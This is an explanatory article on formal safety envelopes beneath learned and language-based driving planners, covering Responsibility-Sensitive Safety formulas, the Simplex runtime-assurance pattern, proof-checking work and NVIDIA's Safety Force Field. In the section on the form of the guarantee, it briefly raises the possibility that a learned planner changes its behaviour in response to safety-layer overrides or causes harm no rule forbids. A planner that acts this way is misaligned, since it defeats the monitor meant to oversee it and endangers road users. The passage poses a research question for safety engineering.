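# Formal safety envelopes beneath learned and language-based driving planners

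## What is a driving safety envelope, and what does it sit beneath?

A driving safety envelope is a set of explicit rules that define which actions an automated vehicle may take in a given situation. The rules are few, and engineers can write each one as a formula. For example, a rule might require the vehicle to keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes, or forbid it from steering so sharply at speed that its tyres lose their grip. Software called the safety layer enforces the rules. It sits between the planner, which decides where the vehicle goes next and how fast, and the brakes and steering. If the planner's output would break a rule, the safety layer replaces it, which is called an override. The best-known envelopes are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe distances that Mobileye published in 2017, and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field (SFF), which is based on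 the space and time that road users need to stop.

### One decision, from camera to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second, or 47 kilometres an hour, and is 18 metres from the stop line at a red light. It senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The planner takes these data and returns a path and a driving command. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the command is two numbers. The first runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, and the second sets the steering. Say the planner's network has detected the red light, but the first number is still 0.3, a gentle push on the throttle.

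The safety layer then calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop at the line, √(2ad), where a is the designers' assumed braking rate and d is the distance left. If a is 4 metres per second squared, this speed is 12 metres per second, so the car is going 1 metre per second too fast. The layer divides that excess by a scaling constant, here 5, and sets an upper limit of −0.2 on the throttle-and-brake number. Because the planner's 0.3 is above this limit, the layer sends the car −0.2, a fifth of full braking, and leaves the steering as it was. The cycle repeats when new sensor data arrive. A command that satisfies every rule passes through unchanged.

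### The planners above the layer

Engineers traditionally built planners by hand from separate modules. One module detects objects, another predicts where they will move, and a third computes a path, while engineers design the data passed between them. After a crash, an engineer can inspect those data to find the stage that failed. But according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026), errors spread from one module to the next, and hand-written rules capture complex, human-like driving poorly.

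An end-to-end driving model does the same job with one neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. Such models drive well in familiar conditions but much less reliably in rare ones. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues used one such model, TransFuser v6, which learned by imitation. They attribute the drop in reliability to networks learning statistical patterns in the training data rather than the physical conditions that make driving safe, so a model with a strong benchmark score can still run a red light.

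Language-based planners take in or produce text as well. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is the most prominent open example. In the original model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), one large network takes in camera images, a record of the car's recent motion and optional text, such as a passenger's command or a navigation instruction. A fixed prompt, reproduced in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), instructs the network to output its reasoning, a short causal explanation, before the path. At an all-way stop, for example, the reasoning listed the stop sign and two vehicles in the intersection as grounds for yielding, and the path did yield. A second network converts the first one's internal state into a path of 64 points, one for every tenth of a second. It works in accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the path within what a car can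 physically drive.

The written reasoning is not a safety check by itself. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, after initial training, the model may name causes that are not in the scene or give an explanation that contradicts its path. To address this, NVIDIA trained the model further with a reward of 1 when the described behaviour matched the path and 0 when it did not, which raised consistency by 37%. This training makes mismatches rarer but does not catch those that still happen on the road.

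The family has since grown. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists two models with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion, whose weights were released in August 2026. These run in data centres, where they serve as teacher models for smaller ones that fit in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), published in November, presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, an in-car model with 2 billion parameters. It produces reasoning only when the situation requires it and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera pixels to a path, during which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 2.2 to 2.6 metres.

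### Broken parts and bad decisions

A car can crash because something in it failed, or because everything worked and the decision was bad. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, separate these cases. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs. The car industry has a standard for it, ISO 26262, which sets targets for how often hardware may fail and prescribes how to develop and test software. Nominal safety concerns whether the car's decisions are sound on the assumption that hardware and software run without error. In 2017, they observed, no standard covered that. A planner that accelerates towards a red light on flawless hardware is functionally safe and nominally unsafe, and this second kind of failure is the one a safety envelope addresses. (The safety layer is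 itself software on a chip, so it needs functional safety of its own.)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that establishing nominal safety by counting crashes would take too much driving to be practical. Human driving produces about one fatal accident per million hours, and they assume that society will demand a thousandfold improvement from machines, or one per billion hours. Gathering evidence for a rate that low takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

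The paper's supporting lemma shows that even 30 billion miles is too little. If a car has an accident with probability p in any given hour, the chance that it gets through 1/p hours without one is at least e⁻², or about 13%. This bound is loose, and for small p the true figure is close to 37%. A car with exactly the accident rate that the test should rule out would therefore pass more than a third of the time. To bring that chance down to 5%, a tester needs about three times the distance, some 90 billion miles, which would take a thousand cars driving day and night more than 340 years. The paper also argues that if a programmer then changes one line of the planning code, the count must start again, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. The problem is worse for a learned planner, since retraining can change every parameter at once.

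They also reject the usual substitutes. Counting how often a safety driver has to step in is a poor measure of safety if the roads were easy, and near-accidents may not predict accidents in the rare, hard cases. If the test is a list of scenarios, developers can fit the car to the list. A simulator, which looks like the best substitute, may match reality for one planner but not for the next. For example, the new planner might do something odd once in a hundred million hours that confuses human drivers but not the simulated ones.

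The argument is sound for a target of one death per billion hours, and anyone who wants that level of assurance has to get it from something other than mileage. It is much weaker against the more modest claim of parity with human drivers. On the same figures, showing parity takes tens of millions of miles, and a thousand cars could drive 90 million in about four months. Restarting the count after every change is also the strictest possible requirement, since it ignores all experience with the previous version.

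### Simplicity in charge of complexity

Proving the planner correct is also impractical. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that mathematical methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to networks of the size that automated vehicles use. The alternative is to leave the planner unproven and prove properties of a smaller program that supervises it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the principle behind this approach, known as the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, described it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

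Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, a single pass checks that the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could even replace the fast program.

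A sorted list can be checked in a single pass, but there is no quick test for whether a driving command is the right one. For physical systems, Sha proposes a weaker test of whether the system would still be in a recoverable state after carrying out the command. The check rejects the command if the state might not be recoverable, and otherwise allows it without proof that it is the right one. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a second, simpler controller, based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747, can handle.

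Whether a state is recoverable depends on the physics. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. An envelope that forbade only collisions would act too late, so it has to forbid every state from which a collision is unavoidable. For a car heading straight at a wall, the boundary is a speed of √(2ad), the same as at the red light.

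Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which such a monitor saved a life. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, which did not require knowing what the pilot was doing or why. It then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert.

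### Veto, projection and selection

A monitor that finds a planner's output unacceptable has to put something in its place, and designs differ in what.

The simplest response is to veto the output and stop. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, uses a separate lidar-based detector and brings the car to a full stop when that detector finds an obstacle the main system has missed. Because there is only one backup action, there is little to verify. But Bansal and colleagues report that the car brakes more than it should, even when the learned components have made no mistake. Hobbs and colleagues add that abrupt switching can wear out actuators and annoy passengers.

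Projection is gentler because the safety layer replaces the planner's command with the nearest permitted one, as in the red-light example. Formally, it picks the permitted command x that minimises ½‖x − x₀‖², where x₀ is the planner's command. In the design of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, each rule limits either steering or throttle and brake, never both, so the permitted set is a rectangle and projection moves any value outside its limits to the nearest limit. This keeps every correction small and traceable to a rule. It also means the layer can add braking or soften a turn but cannot start a swerve that the planner did not.

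With selection, one or more planners propose several paths and the layer picks one that passes its checks. *Mosaic* (2026) chooses between the paths of a learned planner and a rule-based one. *AlpaSafe* (2026) reports a simulated scene in which only one of eight candidate paths from an Alpamayo model had no recorded safety failure. The *AlpaSafe* selector picked that path, while the default choice and a random choice each ended in a collision that was the car's fault. The selector is a learned model, so its choices come with no proof of safety.

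When every candidate is bad, selection fails and the system needs a fallback. In both *Mosaic* and *AutoAgent0* (2026), the last resort is the least-checked action. *Mosaic* makes an emergency stop, which does not have to pass verification. *AutoAgent0* admits a path only after a check and otherwise looks for a recovery manoeuvre. If that fails, it brakes without the assurance of a checked path. Bansal and colleagues try to make last resorts rarer by returning the violated limits to the planner and requesting a second attempt before any override.

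### The form of the guarantee

Bansal and colleagues prove that their system only ever outputs safe actions. The proof takes a few lines because all the difficulty is in its three assumptions. The first is that the check is sound, meaning that any action it passes is safe. The second is that the car starts in a state where a safe fallback exists, and that carrying out the fallback always leads to another such state. The third is that the layer operates within the conditions its designers built it for. Under these assumptions, the output is either an action that passed the check or the fallback, and both are safe.

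*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies similar reasoning to whole paths. The car follows a new plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. Otherwise, it takes the fallback it already has. The car therefore always has a safe path, provided it began with one and its calculation covers everywhere other road users could go. In practice, that calculation assumes that other road users obey certain traffic rules.

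Guarantees for driving envelopes share a general form: if the car's perception is right, the car brakes and steers as modelled, and other road users stay within the assumed limits, then the car does not cause a collision. The guarantee covers only collisions the car causes because no one can promise that it will never be in an accident. As Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car boxed in on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it.

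None of these conditions involves the planner. Hobbs and colleagues see this as the main attraction of the approach, because verification gets no harder as the planner becomes more complex, and a new planner does not require a new proof. They add that a monitor should raise confidence in a system without replacing all confidence in the planner, and that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model.

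However, a learned planner may be less separate from the safety layer than the proofs suggest. The safety layer of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues relies on the planner's own network to detect the red light, so if the network misses the light, the safety layer does too. Perception Simplex avoids this problem by using a separate detector, but a learned planner could undermine the guarantee in other ways, for instance by changing its behaviour in response to overrides or by doing harm that no rule in the envelope forbids. Does a guarantee proved for any planner still hold when the planner is a neural network, and how much of the planner's potential harm does it cover?

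## How does Responsibility-Sensitive Safety decide when to intervene?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) compares the car's distance from each nearby road user, both along the road and across it, with calculated minimums. Under RSS, the situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The car then has a fixed response time, after which it must brake, or stop moving sideways, at no less than a set rate. The calculation uses positions, speeds and assumed limits on braking and acceleration.

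### Five rules and a duty of care

RSS interprets the duty of care, a principle of tort law that requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case, and the answer changes as social norms do. No driver can guard against everything that others might do, so drivers make assumptions about the worst behaviour they need to be ready for. RSS turns such assumptions into formulas. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built it on five common-sense rules:

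1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to agree with human judgement about who is at fault and still be usable in real traffic. A rule that a car's lane changes must never make anyone else slow down would be careful, but on a busy road the car would never get to change lanes. RSS also has to be practical to verify, which is difficult if a harmless-looking action now can make a crash unavoidable much later. RSS therefore chooses its distances so that a car that is safe now, and responds correctly when that changes, never gets into a position where a crash is unavoidable.

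### The gap to the car in front

For two cars travelling in the same direction, RSS calculates the gap from a bad case. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes some time to respond and speeds up in the meantime, then brakes only moderately until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)),

where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
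- ρ is the response time,
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time,
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car must then apply, and
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during the response time. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

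Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. These values are illustrative, since the paper leaves the choice to regulators. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and reaches 21 metres per second, then needs another 55.125 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) points out that new drivers learn to leave two to three seconds.

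Suppose the gap shrinks to 40 metres. For half a second the planner keeps control, as long as the car accelerates by no more than 2 metres per second squared. After that, the safety layer must make the car brake at 4 or more until the gap is safe again. If the front car holds its speed, a quarter of a second of braking is enough, because it slows the rear car to 19 metres per second, at which the required gap is only 34.8 metres. If the front car brakes at the full 8, the rear car may have to keep braking until it stops just behind the front car. A car that is stationary in a dangerous situation must not set off.

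The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it works only if they cannot touch while both are still moving. This is why b_min has to be smaller than b_max, a condition that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls crucial to the proof. Without it the formula can fail. Suppose a rear car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared with no delay, behind a car travelling at 15 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The rear car stops in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the gap shrinks by 3.1 metres before the speeds match, so a car following any closer than that would crash. A designer who raises b_min because an automated car has good brakes needs to keep it below b_max or use a different formula.

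### Oncoming cars and neighbouring lanes

The first rule does not always put the blame on the car behind. If the front car rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind it, most people would blame the front car. RSS therefore uses a separate formula for cars that are moving towards each other, in which both have to brake:

d = ½(v₁ + v₁′)ρ + v₁′²/(2·b_c) + ½(v₂ + v₂′)ρ + v₂′²/(2·b_min).

Here v₁ is the speed of the car travelling in the correct direction for its lane, and v₂ is the speed of the car going the wrong way. The primes mark their speeds after they have accelerated throughout the response time. The car going the correct way may brake more gently, at b_c, than the car going the wrong way. If both are travelling at 20 metres per second and b_c is 3, with the other values as before, the minimum distance is 149 metres.

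Sideways distance works in a similar way. Each car may drift towards the other during the response time and must then brake its sideways motion to zero. Let v₁ and v₂ now be the sideways velocities of the left and right cars, with motion to the right counted as positive. The minimum distance between their sides is

d = μ + max(0, ½(v₁ + v₁′)ρ + v₁′²/(2·b_lat) − ½(v₂ + v₂′)ρ + v₂′²/(2·b_lat)),

where v₁′ = v₁ + ρ·a_lat and v₂′ = v₂ − ρ·a_lat, and a_lat and b_lat are the sideways limits on acceleration and braking. The margin μ is there because no moving car holds a perfectly straight line, and RSS counts small wobbles within it as no sideways motion at all. With ρ = 0.5, a_lat = 0.2, b_lat = 0.8 and μ = 0.1, two cars that are driving straight need 16 centimetres between them. If one drifts towards the other at half a metre per second, they need 63.

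On a bend, RSS defines "along" and "across" relative to the lane. It maps each curved lane onto a straight one and measures sideways position as a fraction of the lane's width, so a car that follows the edge of a widening lane does not count as moving sideways.

### Which car has to respond, and how

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when the distances between two cars along the road and across it are both unsafe, because a collision requires the cars to be close in both directions at once. Cars normally drive side by side on a motorway with no gap along the road, or in the same lane with no gap across it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this test.

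A situation becomes dangerous when the distance between two cars is unsafe both along the road and sideways. The proper response is in whichever direction became unsafe last. If that was along the road, and the cars are travelling in the same direction, the rear car must brake and the front car must not brake harder than b_max. If it was sideways, both cars must stop any sideways motion towards each other and may then move only apart.

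RSS uses this ordering to define a reckless cut-in. Suppose a car moves into the next lane 20 metres ahead of another car, where the safe gap is 40 metres. The gap along the road was already unsafe, so the sideways distance is the last to drop below its safe minimum, and the response must be sideways. The car behind is driving straight and has no sideways motion to stop, so the car cutting in must respond. If it had moved over 50 metres ahead, the sideways distance would have dropped below its minimum first, without danger. If the gap then shrank below 40 metres, the car behind would have to brake.

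Overtaking works the same way. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies RSS to a list of common crash types from the US road safety regulator. If an overtaking car enters the oncoming lane when the approaching car is already too close, only the overtaking car has to respond, by returning to its own lane. If it enters at a safe distance and the two cars then get too close, both have to brake.

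Under these duties, a road user is formally at fault for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. More than one road user may be at fault. Formal fault may differ from legal fault.

### When someone else fails to respond

A car that made only its basic proper response could be hit by another car drifting into it and still not be to blame. The fifth rule closes this gap, and the paper uses three definitions to specify how.

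Definition 11 introduces naive prediction, a simple forecast in which the other road user keeps its current acceleration and, if it is slowing down, stays stopped once it reaches zero speed. Definition 12 describes an evasive manoeuvre, a planned movement over a fixed period that avoids a collision if the forecast is right and ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous. The manoeuvre is "legal" if its first acceleration is compatible with the car's proper response to everyone else, and if the car never exceeds the sideways acceleration limit, accelerates by more than a or brakes harder than b_max. Under Definition 13, if the situation is dangerous, the other car has failed to respond properly and a legal evasive manoeuvre exists, the car must carry one out in addition to its basic response.

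In the cut-in example, the car behind must therefore brake if that would prevent a crash, even though the other car caused the danger. It may brake no harder than b_max, which protects the traffic behind it that has allowed only for braking up to that limit. "Legal" refers only to these limits, not to lane lines.

Mobileye presents RSS as a way to avoid predicting what people will do, because the distances allow for any behaviour within the limits. The evasive duty is weaker in this respect, since RSS requires the manoeuvre to work only if the other driver carries on as before. If that driver also swerves, perhaps in the same direction, the manoeuvre can fail. RSS could hardly demand more, because the other driver has already broken the rules that made the worst case predictable.

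### Who goes first at a junction

RSS measures each car along its own route, because at a T-junction the direction along one road runs across the other. If it measured both cars relative to the main road, a car approaching on the side road would have a high sideways speed, and a car on the main road would have to slow down for it despite having priority. RSS then defines a safe distance in three ways, each with its own response.

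The cars are safe if the one without priority can still stop before entering the other's route. If it no longer can, it must brake, and the car with priority may drive on normally. The cars are also safe if the one farther from the crossing point could stop behind the nearer one even if the nearer one braked hard. If the situation then becomes dangerous, the car behind must brake even if it has priority. Finally, the cars are safe if they cannot reach the same point at the same time, for example when one is creeping into the junction and the other can pass. If their possible arrival times start to overlap, both must brake.

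Under the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", a car with a green light has priority over traffic facing a red one, but it must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. The rule also lets an automated car on a side road pull out in front of traffic that has time to slow down. Otherwise, the car might wait indefinitely in dense traffic.

The driver with priority can therefore bear all the formal fault for hitting a car that pulled out. Mobileye concedes that people would often partly blame the car that pulled out. It replies that RSS never clears an automated car that people would hold responsible, because an automated car with priority always yields when it must. That is a good answer when the automated car has priority. But if an automated car pulls out and a human driver with priority fails to brake, RSS clears the automated car even though people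 might blame it.

Car parks have no routes to measure along, so RSS considers the sets of paths each vehicle could take, assuming a braking car roughly follows an arc. Two vehicles are at a safe distance if they could both brake without colliding, or if exactly one of them could avoid a collision by braking while the other drove on.

### People on foot and people out of sight

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies the same method to pedestrians, with different numbers. Someone standing in a residential street might move in any direction. If they take half a second to respond, and both speed up and slow down at no more than 2 metres per second squared, they can travel up to 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 kilometres an hour, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres, but its own parameters produce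 only about 5.

Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, but on a fast road a car may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If someone steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If it is already too close to stop, it is not formally at fault for hitting them.

The hardest cases are road users that the car cannot see. RSS starts from the cautious assumption that someone might come out of any hidden place at any speed, but it exempts two kinds of situation as unreasonable. The first involves hidden road users moving at speeds outside limits set for that place. The second could have come about only because someone had already broken the rules. Without any exemptions, a car at a blind junction could never pull out, because there is always some speed at which an unseen car would arrive in time to hit it.

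The second exemption matters on motorways. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop. Many drivers follow more closely than that, although the car in front might be hiding a stationary one. RSS allows this because the car in front should itself be keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the car in front instead swerves at the last moment, the follower must brake and take any evasive action it can. If the follower still crashes, it is not responsible, and the car that swerved was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such a crash may have no clear culprit.

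The first exemption covers a child behind a parked car. In Mobileye's example, the car's camera cannot detect the child until they are 0.3 metres apart along the road. To be sure of stopping, the car would have to travel at less than 1 metre per second, which is slower than walking pace. Under Mobileye's rule, the car is instead not to blame if it was driving at a reasonable speed, did not accelerate once the child was visible, braked after the response time, and had a lower average speed than the child up to the collision. The final version of the paper, from October 2018, uses a more general rule that limits the sideways speed a car has to expect from hidden road users, so the car may assume that no child will dash out. Both rules are decisions about acceptable risk, and neither guarantees that the car will avoid hitting a child who runs out.

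### Why universal compliance rules out collisions

If everyone on the road follows these rules, there are no collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and prove it by induction, showing that each period of driving ends in a state where the same argument applies again.

The proof starts with two cars at rest. A stationary car may not set off in a dangerous situation, so when the first car moves, at least one of the two distances is safe. The cars cannot touch until both distances are unsafe. If that never happens, the cars do not collide and the proof is finished.

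Suppose the situation becomes dangerous at time t_b. Immediately before t_b, the cars were still a safe distance apart in one direction, either longitudinal or lateral. By definition, a safe distance leaves enough room for the worst permitted behaviour during the response time, followed by the required braking. If both cars make the proper response from t_b onwards, they therefore cannot touch before the danger ends or they stop getting closer in that direction. If the danger has ended, the argument starts again from there. If the cars have only stopped getting closer, it starts again when they next reach a non-dangerous situation, and if they never do, they never collide.

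A rear car that always responds properly will not hit the car in front, even if other drivers do not comply with RSS, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than b_max nor reverses. This version of the guarantee matters more on today's roads because most drivers have never heard of RSS.

The proof deals with two cars at a time, but a real car must respond properly to all its neighbours at once. RSS makes this possible by choosing duties that never conflict. Each neighbour ahead can only lower the limit on the car's acceleration, so the car calculates a limit for each one and obeys the lowest. If one neighbour requires braking at 3 m/s² or more and another at 4 m/s² or more, braking at 4 m/s² satisfies both. Traffic behind requires only that the car brake no harder than b_max. Since b_min is smaller than b_max, the car can always meet the requirements from ahead and behind. The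 paper calls this a star-shaped calculation because it covers the car's relation to each neighbour but not the neighbours' relations to one another. The number of checks therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, because the car doesn't have to analyse every combination of what they might do.

Adding one rule to RSS could create conflicting requirements. Suppose a car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind. If the car in front braked at the same moment, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once. The software would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computing, and the proof would need a different method.

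Hidden road users require an additional step, since a car cannot respond to something it does not know is there. The paper shows by induction on distance that if everyone obeys the rules for hidden road users, they all behave as if they could see one another. Two road users 10 centimetres apart can see each other. If two that are further apart cannot, a third must be between them, and it is already responding properly to both. The other two therefore may not dismiss the situation as unreasonable, so they must allow for each other too. As written, the argument covers only views that another road user blocks, not the paper's example of a building at a junction, where safety depends on both cars keeping within the assumed speeds.

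### Checking the proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand, and others have since tried to make them more precise. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) translated the straight-road rules from a pre-final version into formal logic. They found that RSS allows for a delay in responding to danger but assumes that cars notice it instantly, although sensors and software take time. They argue that cars using the same formulas with out-of-date measurements can crash even though all of them follow the rules.

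Including the sensing delay in ρ restores the guarantee if the car's information about itself and its neighbours is equally old. A car that notices the danger 0.2 seconds late would then have 0.3 seconds of its 0.5-second ρ left to respond. Roohi and colleagues allow the two delays to differ and to change over time, and did not find a clear way to restore the guarantee in that case.

Delays also complicate the assignment of blame, because two cars may measure the start of the danger differently. In a lane change where the safe gap is 40.4 metres, the car changing lanes may measure 40.5 metres and the car behind 40.3. By the first measurement, the lane change is safe and the car behind must resolve any later danger. By the second, the first car has cut in and must go back. Each car can therefore calculate that the other has to act. The evasive duty still requires the car behind to prevent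 the crash if it can, but it does not determine who was at fault. Roohi and colleagues showed that a car that follows the rules never bears formal fault, which is true by definition, but they left open whether every collision has at least one party that does.

Hasuo gave RSS a clearer logical structure, in which each rule pairs a condition the car can check from current measurements with a proper response. A rule is sound if starting its response at any moment when its condition is true prevents a collision. If the rules are sound, the car is safe as long as, at every moment, some rule's condition is true or the car is carrying out a rule's response that it began while that rule's condition was true. In a Simplex architecture, the safety layer therefore takes over just before the last true condition becomes false, and returns control to the planner when a condition is true again.

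In Hasuo's account, much remains to be proved, because rules have to be designed and proved correct separately for each of a great many kinds of traffic scenario. Where no rule applies, the planner operates as well as it can, without a guarantee. The separate claim that a proper response is also responsible behaviour cannot be strictly proved, because the five common-sense rules are not mathematical statements.

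Later work has tried to make new rules easier to derive. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) uses a logic called dFHL, which extends a standard method for proving programs correct so that it also covers things that move continuously, such as cars. Engineers can use it to divide a complicated scenario into parts, prove each part and combine the proofs. One test case is pulling over on a motorway. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the original rules can prevent a crash there without getting the car to the hard shoulder. The extended version works backwards from the stopping place to find the conditions that each lane change must meet, so the proof covers reaching that place as well as avoiding a crash.

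Strauss and Mitsch (2023) made the most thorough check of the original formulas in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to verify the rules for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two approaching each other. They also proved that the minimum distances are as small as they can be. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. A designer who finds the 40.4-metre gap too cautious therefore has to change the assumptions about response times and braking, because no other formula can safely shorten it. They left the sideways rules for future research. Their proofs do not carry over directly because a car has to stop before it can reverse direction along the road, which keeps the same-direction and oncoming cases separate, but it can drift left and then right without stopping.

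## How does Nvidia's Safety Force Field work, and how does it differ?

The Safety Force Field (SFF) checks whether road users could all still brake to a stop without hitting one another. It projects each road user's emergency stop forward in space and time. When two projections overlap, both road users must act at least as safely as if they were making their emergency stops. NVIDIA released the model in March 2019, about a year and a half after RSS appeared. At zero response time the two models require the same following distance, but they differ on steering, cut-ins and right of way.

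### The safety procedure and the claimed set

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) begins with a car driving towards a wall. The car's safety procedure is to brake quickly and firmly until it stops. On a graph with distance on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, the car traces a band that steepens as it slows and becomes vertical once it stops. The wall never moves, so it is a vertical line. The car avoids the wall if it starts braking before the band for its emergency stop would cross that line.

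SFF gives each car two braking schedules. The slower one is the safety procedure, and a car carrying it out must brake at least that hard. The other is the hardest braking the car can manage, which drivers behind need to allow for. The claimed set is all the space and time the car could sweep through between the two. In one example from NVIDIA's patent application, *Safety Procedure Analysis for Obstacle Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nister, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a car at 60 miles an hour stops in four seconds on the slower schedule and three on the faster. If it braked steadily, it would stop between 40 and 54 metres ahead.

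The central rule is that road users must apply their safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets intersect and for as long as the sets intersect. This works because a claimed set does not grow during the safety procedure: a car that has begun its emergency stop can only end up somewhere it had already claimed. If two cars both start braking just before their claimed sets would overlap, the sets stay separate and the cars do not collide.

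### Two cases on a straight road

Suppose two cars drive towards each other, each at 15 metres per second, and the safety procedure for each is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop, so their claimed sets touch when the cars are 45 metres apart. Until then, SFF places no limit on either car. At 45 metres both must brake, because one car's braking is not enough if the other keeps going. RSS gives the same 45 metres if the response time is zero and both cars brake at that rate.

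Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 metres per second. The follower must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, which stops it within 50 metres. The leader can brake at up to 8, which would stop it in 25. Their claimed sets touch at a gap of 25 metres, and the RSS formula gives the same distance at zero response time. Only the follower has to react. The leader's own safety procedure is to brake, but no other action would be less helpful here, so the leader only has to avoid braking harder than its maximum schedule.

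The earlier RSS example required 40.4 metres at these speeds because it included half a second of response time. SFF leaves response time out of the rule and makes each car responsible for starting to brake on time. Nistér and colleagues argue that a standard should constrain behaviour that others can observe, whether a car takes a tenth of a second to react or a whole second. In practice, a car that reacts more slowly still needs a larger gap. If the follower holds its speed for half a second while the leader is already braking at 8 m/s², it needs 35 metres. RSS requires about 5 metres more because it allows for the follower speeding up during the response time. In the patent application, the car instead predicts its own motion from commands it has already sent.

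Claimed sets also reveal collisions that would happen while both cars are still moving, which the original RSS formula can miss. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) extends the formula to cover these cases.

### The safety potential

On a straight road it is easy to see which actions make an overlap worse. With steering, or with paths that cross at an angle, SFF needs a way to measure it. The safety potential, ρ, is a number that is positive when two claimed sets overlap and zero when they are clearly apart. In one version from the patent application,

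ρ = (t_A − t_c) + (t_B − t_c),

where t_c is the time at which the claimed sets first meet, and t_A and t_B are the times at which cars A and B would come to a stop.

If the two oncoming cars are only 40 metres apart and both brake at 5 metres per second squared, they meet after 2 seconds, each still travelling at 5 metres per second. Each would have needed one more second to stop, so ρ is 2 seconds. The more braking time the cars still need when they meet, the faster they hit each other, so ρ also roughly indicates how severe the crash would be.

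The safety potential depends on the state of both cars, x_A and x_B, meaning their positions, directions and speeds. The chain rule from calculus splits its rate of change into two parts:

dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x_A)·(dx_A/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x_B)·(dx_B/dt).

At any moment, car A's driver controls only the first term, and car B's driver controls only the second. If both cars in the example brake as required, ρ stays at 2. If car A first holds its speed for a tenth of a second while car B brakes, ρ rises to about 2.3, and the whole increase comes from car A's term.

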